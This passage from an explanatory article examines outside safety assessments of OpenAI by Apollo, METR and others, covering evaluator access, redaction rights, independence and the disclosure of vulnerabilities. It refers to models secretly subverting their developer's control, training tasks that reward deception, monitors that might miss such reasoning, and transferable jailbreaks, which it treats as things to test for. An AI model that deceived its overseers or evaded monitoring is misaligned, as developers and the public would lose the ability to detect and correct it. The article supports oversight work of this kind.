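| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, some researchers | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
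| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Findings, except results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed.)

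A team of six from Apollo has four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce has six weeks and intends to return with broader access for about eight more in early 2027.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

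OpenAI can limit these assessments before and after the testing. Mother Jones reports that it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that in many cases it approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they can talk to. After the testing, Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information from the report, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

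### Apollo's rule on what employees say

Apollo's terms are stricter for what its assessors learn from conversations with employees. They can publish information based on these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two days during training. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for a two-day gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused and the records weren't available, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to its monitoring, and that Apollo therefore couldn't conclude that monitoring had been continuous. Readers would learn that something was unresolved, but not what the engineer had said.

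The rule prevents a misremembered remark from being published as a finding and a trade secret from being disclosed in conversation. But to get an attestation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it heard, which may identify the employee. If employees outside the approved group contact the assessors, the assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with bad news about the company would therefore have good reason not to share it.

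OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, apparently over information sharing in an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may also make colleagues more careful about what they tell assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly.

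Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another. Apollo needs independent evidence before it can publish something it heard in conversation, and these messages might have provided it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list.

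The agreements fall short of the September promise but are a real advance on earlier outside tests, because few outsiders have been able to examine a leading company's training runs and internal monitoring. None of the four is mainly a check on whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though Anthropic gives such checks as one purpose of embedding evaluators.

### Who controls the findings

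Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

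The fear is reasonable, although Reuters cites no case in which an evaluator has done this. NPR reports that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and one of them, METR, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An embedded evaluator may also see training methods that an ordinary tester would never see.

But a strict ban would stop an organisation that had worked with one company from working with the others, so it could not compare them using non-public information from each. METR made such a comparison in May 2026, of the risks from AI agents used inside four companies. A ban that applied only to individuals would do less harm, and an evaluator could use clean teams, with different people handling each company's secrets.

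Evaluators object mainly to the company's control over the report. Another person, with knowledge of past dealings, told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. This was true of information about the main model's training in the Hugging Face inquiry. If the company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can remove embarrassing evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so in good faith. Evaluators also depend on the company for future access, so they have a reason to soften their findings without being asked.

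Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said it wasn't accurate to describe all of its discussions as seeking significant control. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full texts. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

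The terms may have changed during the talks. The two people said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have shifted. Anthropic's reply still leaves it with a right of approval over new evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". OpenAI had required such approval in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public post.

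Evaluators had already set out minimum conditions in a public letter on 18 September. As quoted by AFP, they asked that evaluators not be owned or governed by leading AI companies, have "other significant commercial business with them" or accept payment that depends on their findings. The signatories, who included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and numbered more than 200 by October, also want independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Accenture would probably fail the second condition because it has other business with Anthropic.

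METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has other ties to them. According to NPR, it said in one report that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Barring everyone with such ties might leave very few people who could do the work.

### How a report can state what is missing

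Four arrangements from 2026 gave the evaluator different rights to tell readers about the owner's control.

| Assessment | OpenAI's control over publication | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approval of the post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Monitoring pilot | Public summary only, with a right to redact | That OpenAI could redact, but not independently what it had redacted |
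| Hugging Face inquiry | Redaction of anything non-public except the scope and terms | Whether redactions affected the conclusions, with agreed wording to describe them |
| Apollo's assessment | Redaction of confidential information, and attestation of what employees say | How redactions affect the conclusions, and when OpenAI refuses to attest |

Assessors should mark each redaction where it occurs in the report, name the kind of information removed and explain what readers can no longer check. Suppose an assessor reviews 400 training tasks and finds that 12 reward deception. If the owner removes the 400 as a trade secret, readers can't tell whether the problem affects most of the training or almost none of it. The assessor could instead write "fewer than one task in twenty", which hides the total but still shows that the problem is rare. If the owner won't allow even that, the assessor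 should report that such tasks exist and that the owner doesn't allow disclosure of how common they are.

Evaluators need to weaken some conclusions when evidence is withheld from them or from readers. If the public version of a report leaves out all the evidence for a claim, the evaluator should state that readers have only the evaluator's word for it. Claims that something didn't happen need particular care. "We found no attempts at subversion" is much weaker if the owner withheld some of the transcripts, and the evaluator should limit the claim to the transcripts they saw.

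A standard statement at the top of the report also helps. In the Hugging Face report, the investigators state whether they think OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe in the text. If evaluators publish such a statement whenever it is true, readers can take its absence as a warning that something is missing. This works only if the model's owner can't edit the statement.

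Several evaluators have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. In one disclosure, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, reported that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing its Astra model, but that SecureBio had received four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio also disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its assessment, so readers can take this into account.

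### Handling the vulnerabilities a test finds

A tester who publishes a working attack at once may help criminals use it. The usual solution in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the tester tells the owner privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. For example, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent through flaws that OpenAI fixed before describing them publicly that September. OpenAI says the flaws could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

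A fix may block only the reported prompt, so the tester should try new variants afterwards, as UK AISI did with OpenAI. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this. A contract can prevent this uncertainty by giving the tester the right to retest and publish the result.

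Jailbreaks sometimes work on several companies' models, and a strict confidentiality agreement could also forbid the tester to warn the other companies. The agreement should therefore specify whom the tester may warn and when, including outside companies whose systems a test has affected. Premature publicity could also harm those outside companies. Wijk and colleagues left out search terms that named outside services nobody had yet publicly linked to the Hugging Face incident.

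In March 2024, more than 200 people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing and direct channels for reporting flaws, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. They feared that companies would ban their accounts or take legal action if they tested models without explicit approval. A safe harbor would remove that threat and leave researchers without a contract free to publish, but they would still have only the access that any customer has.
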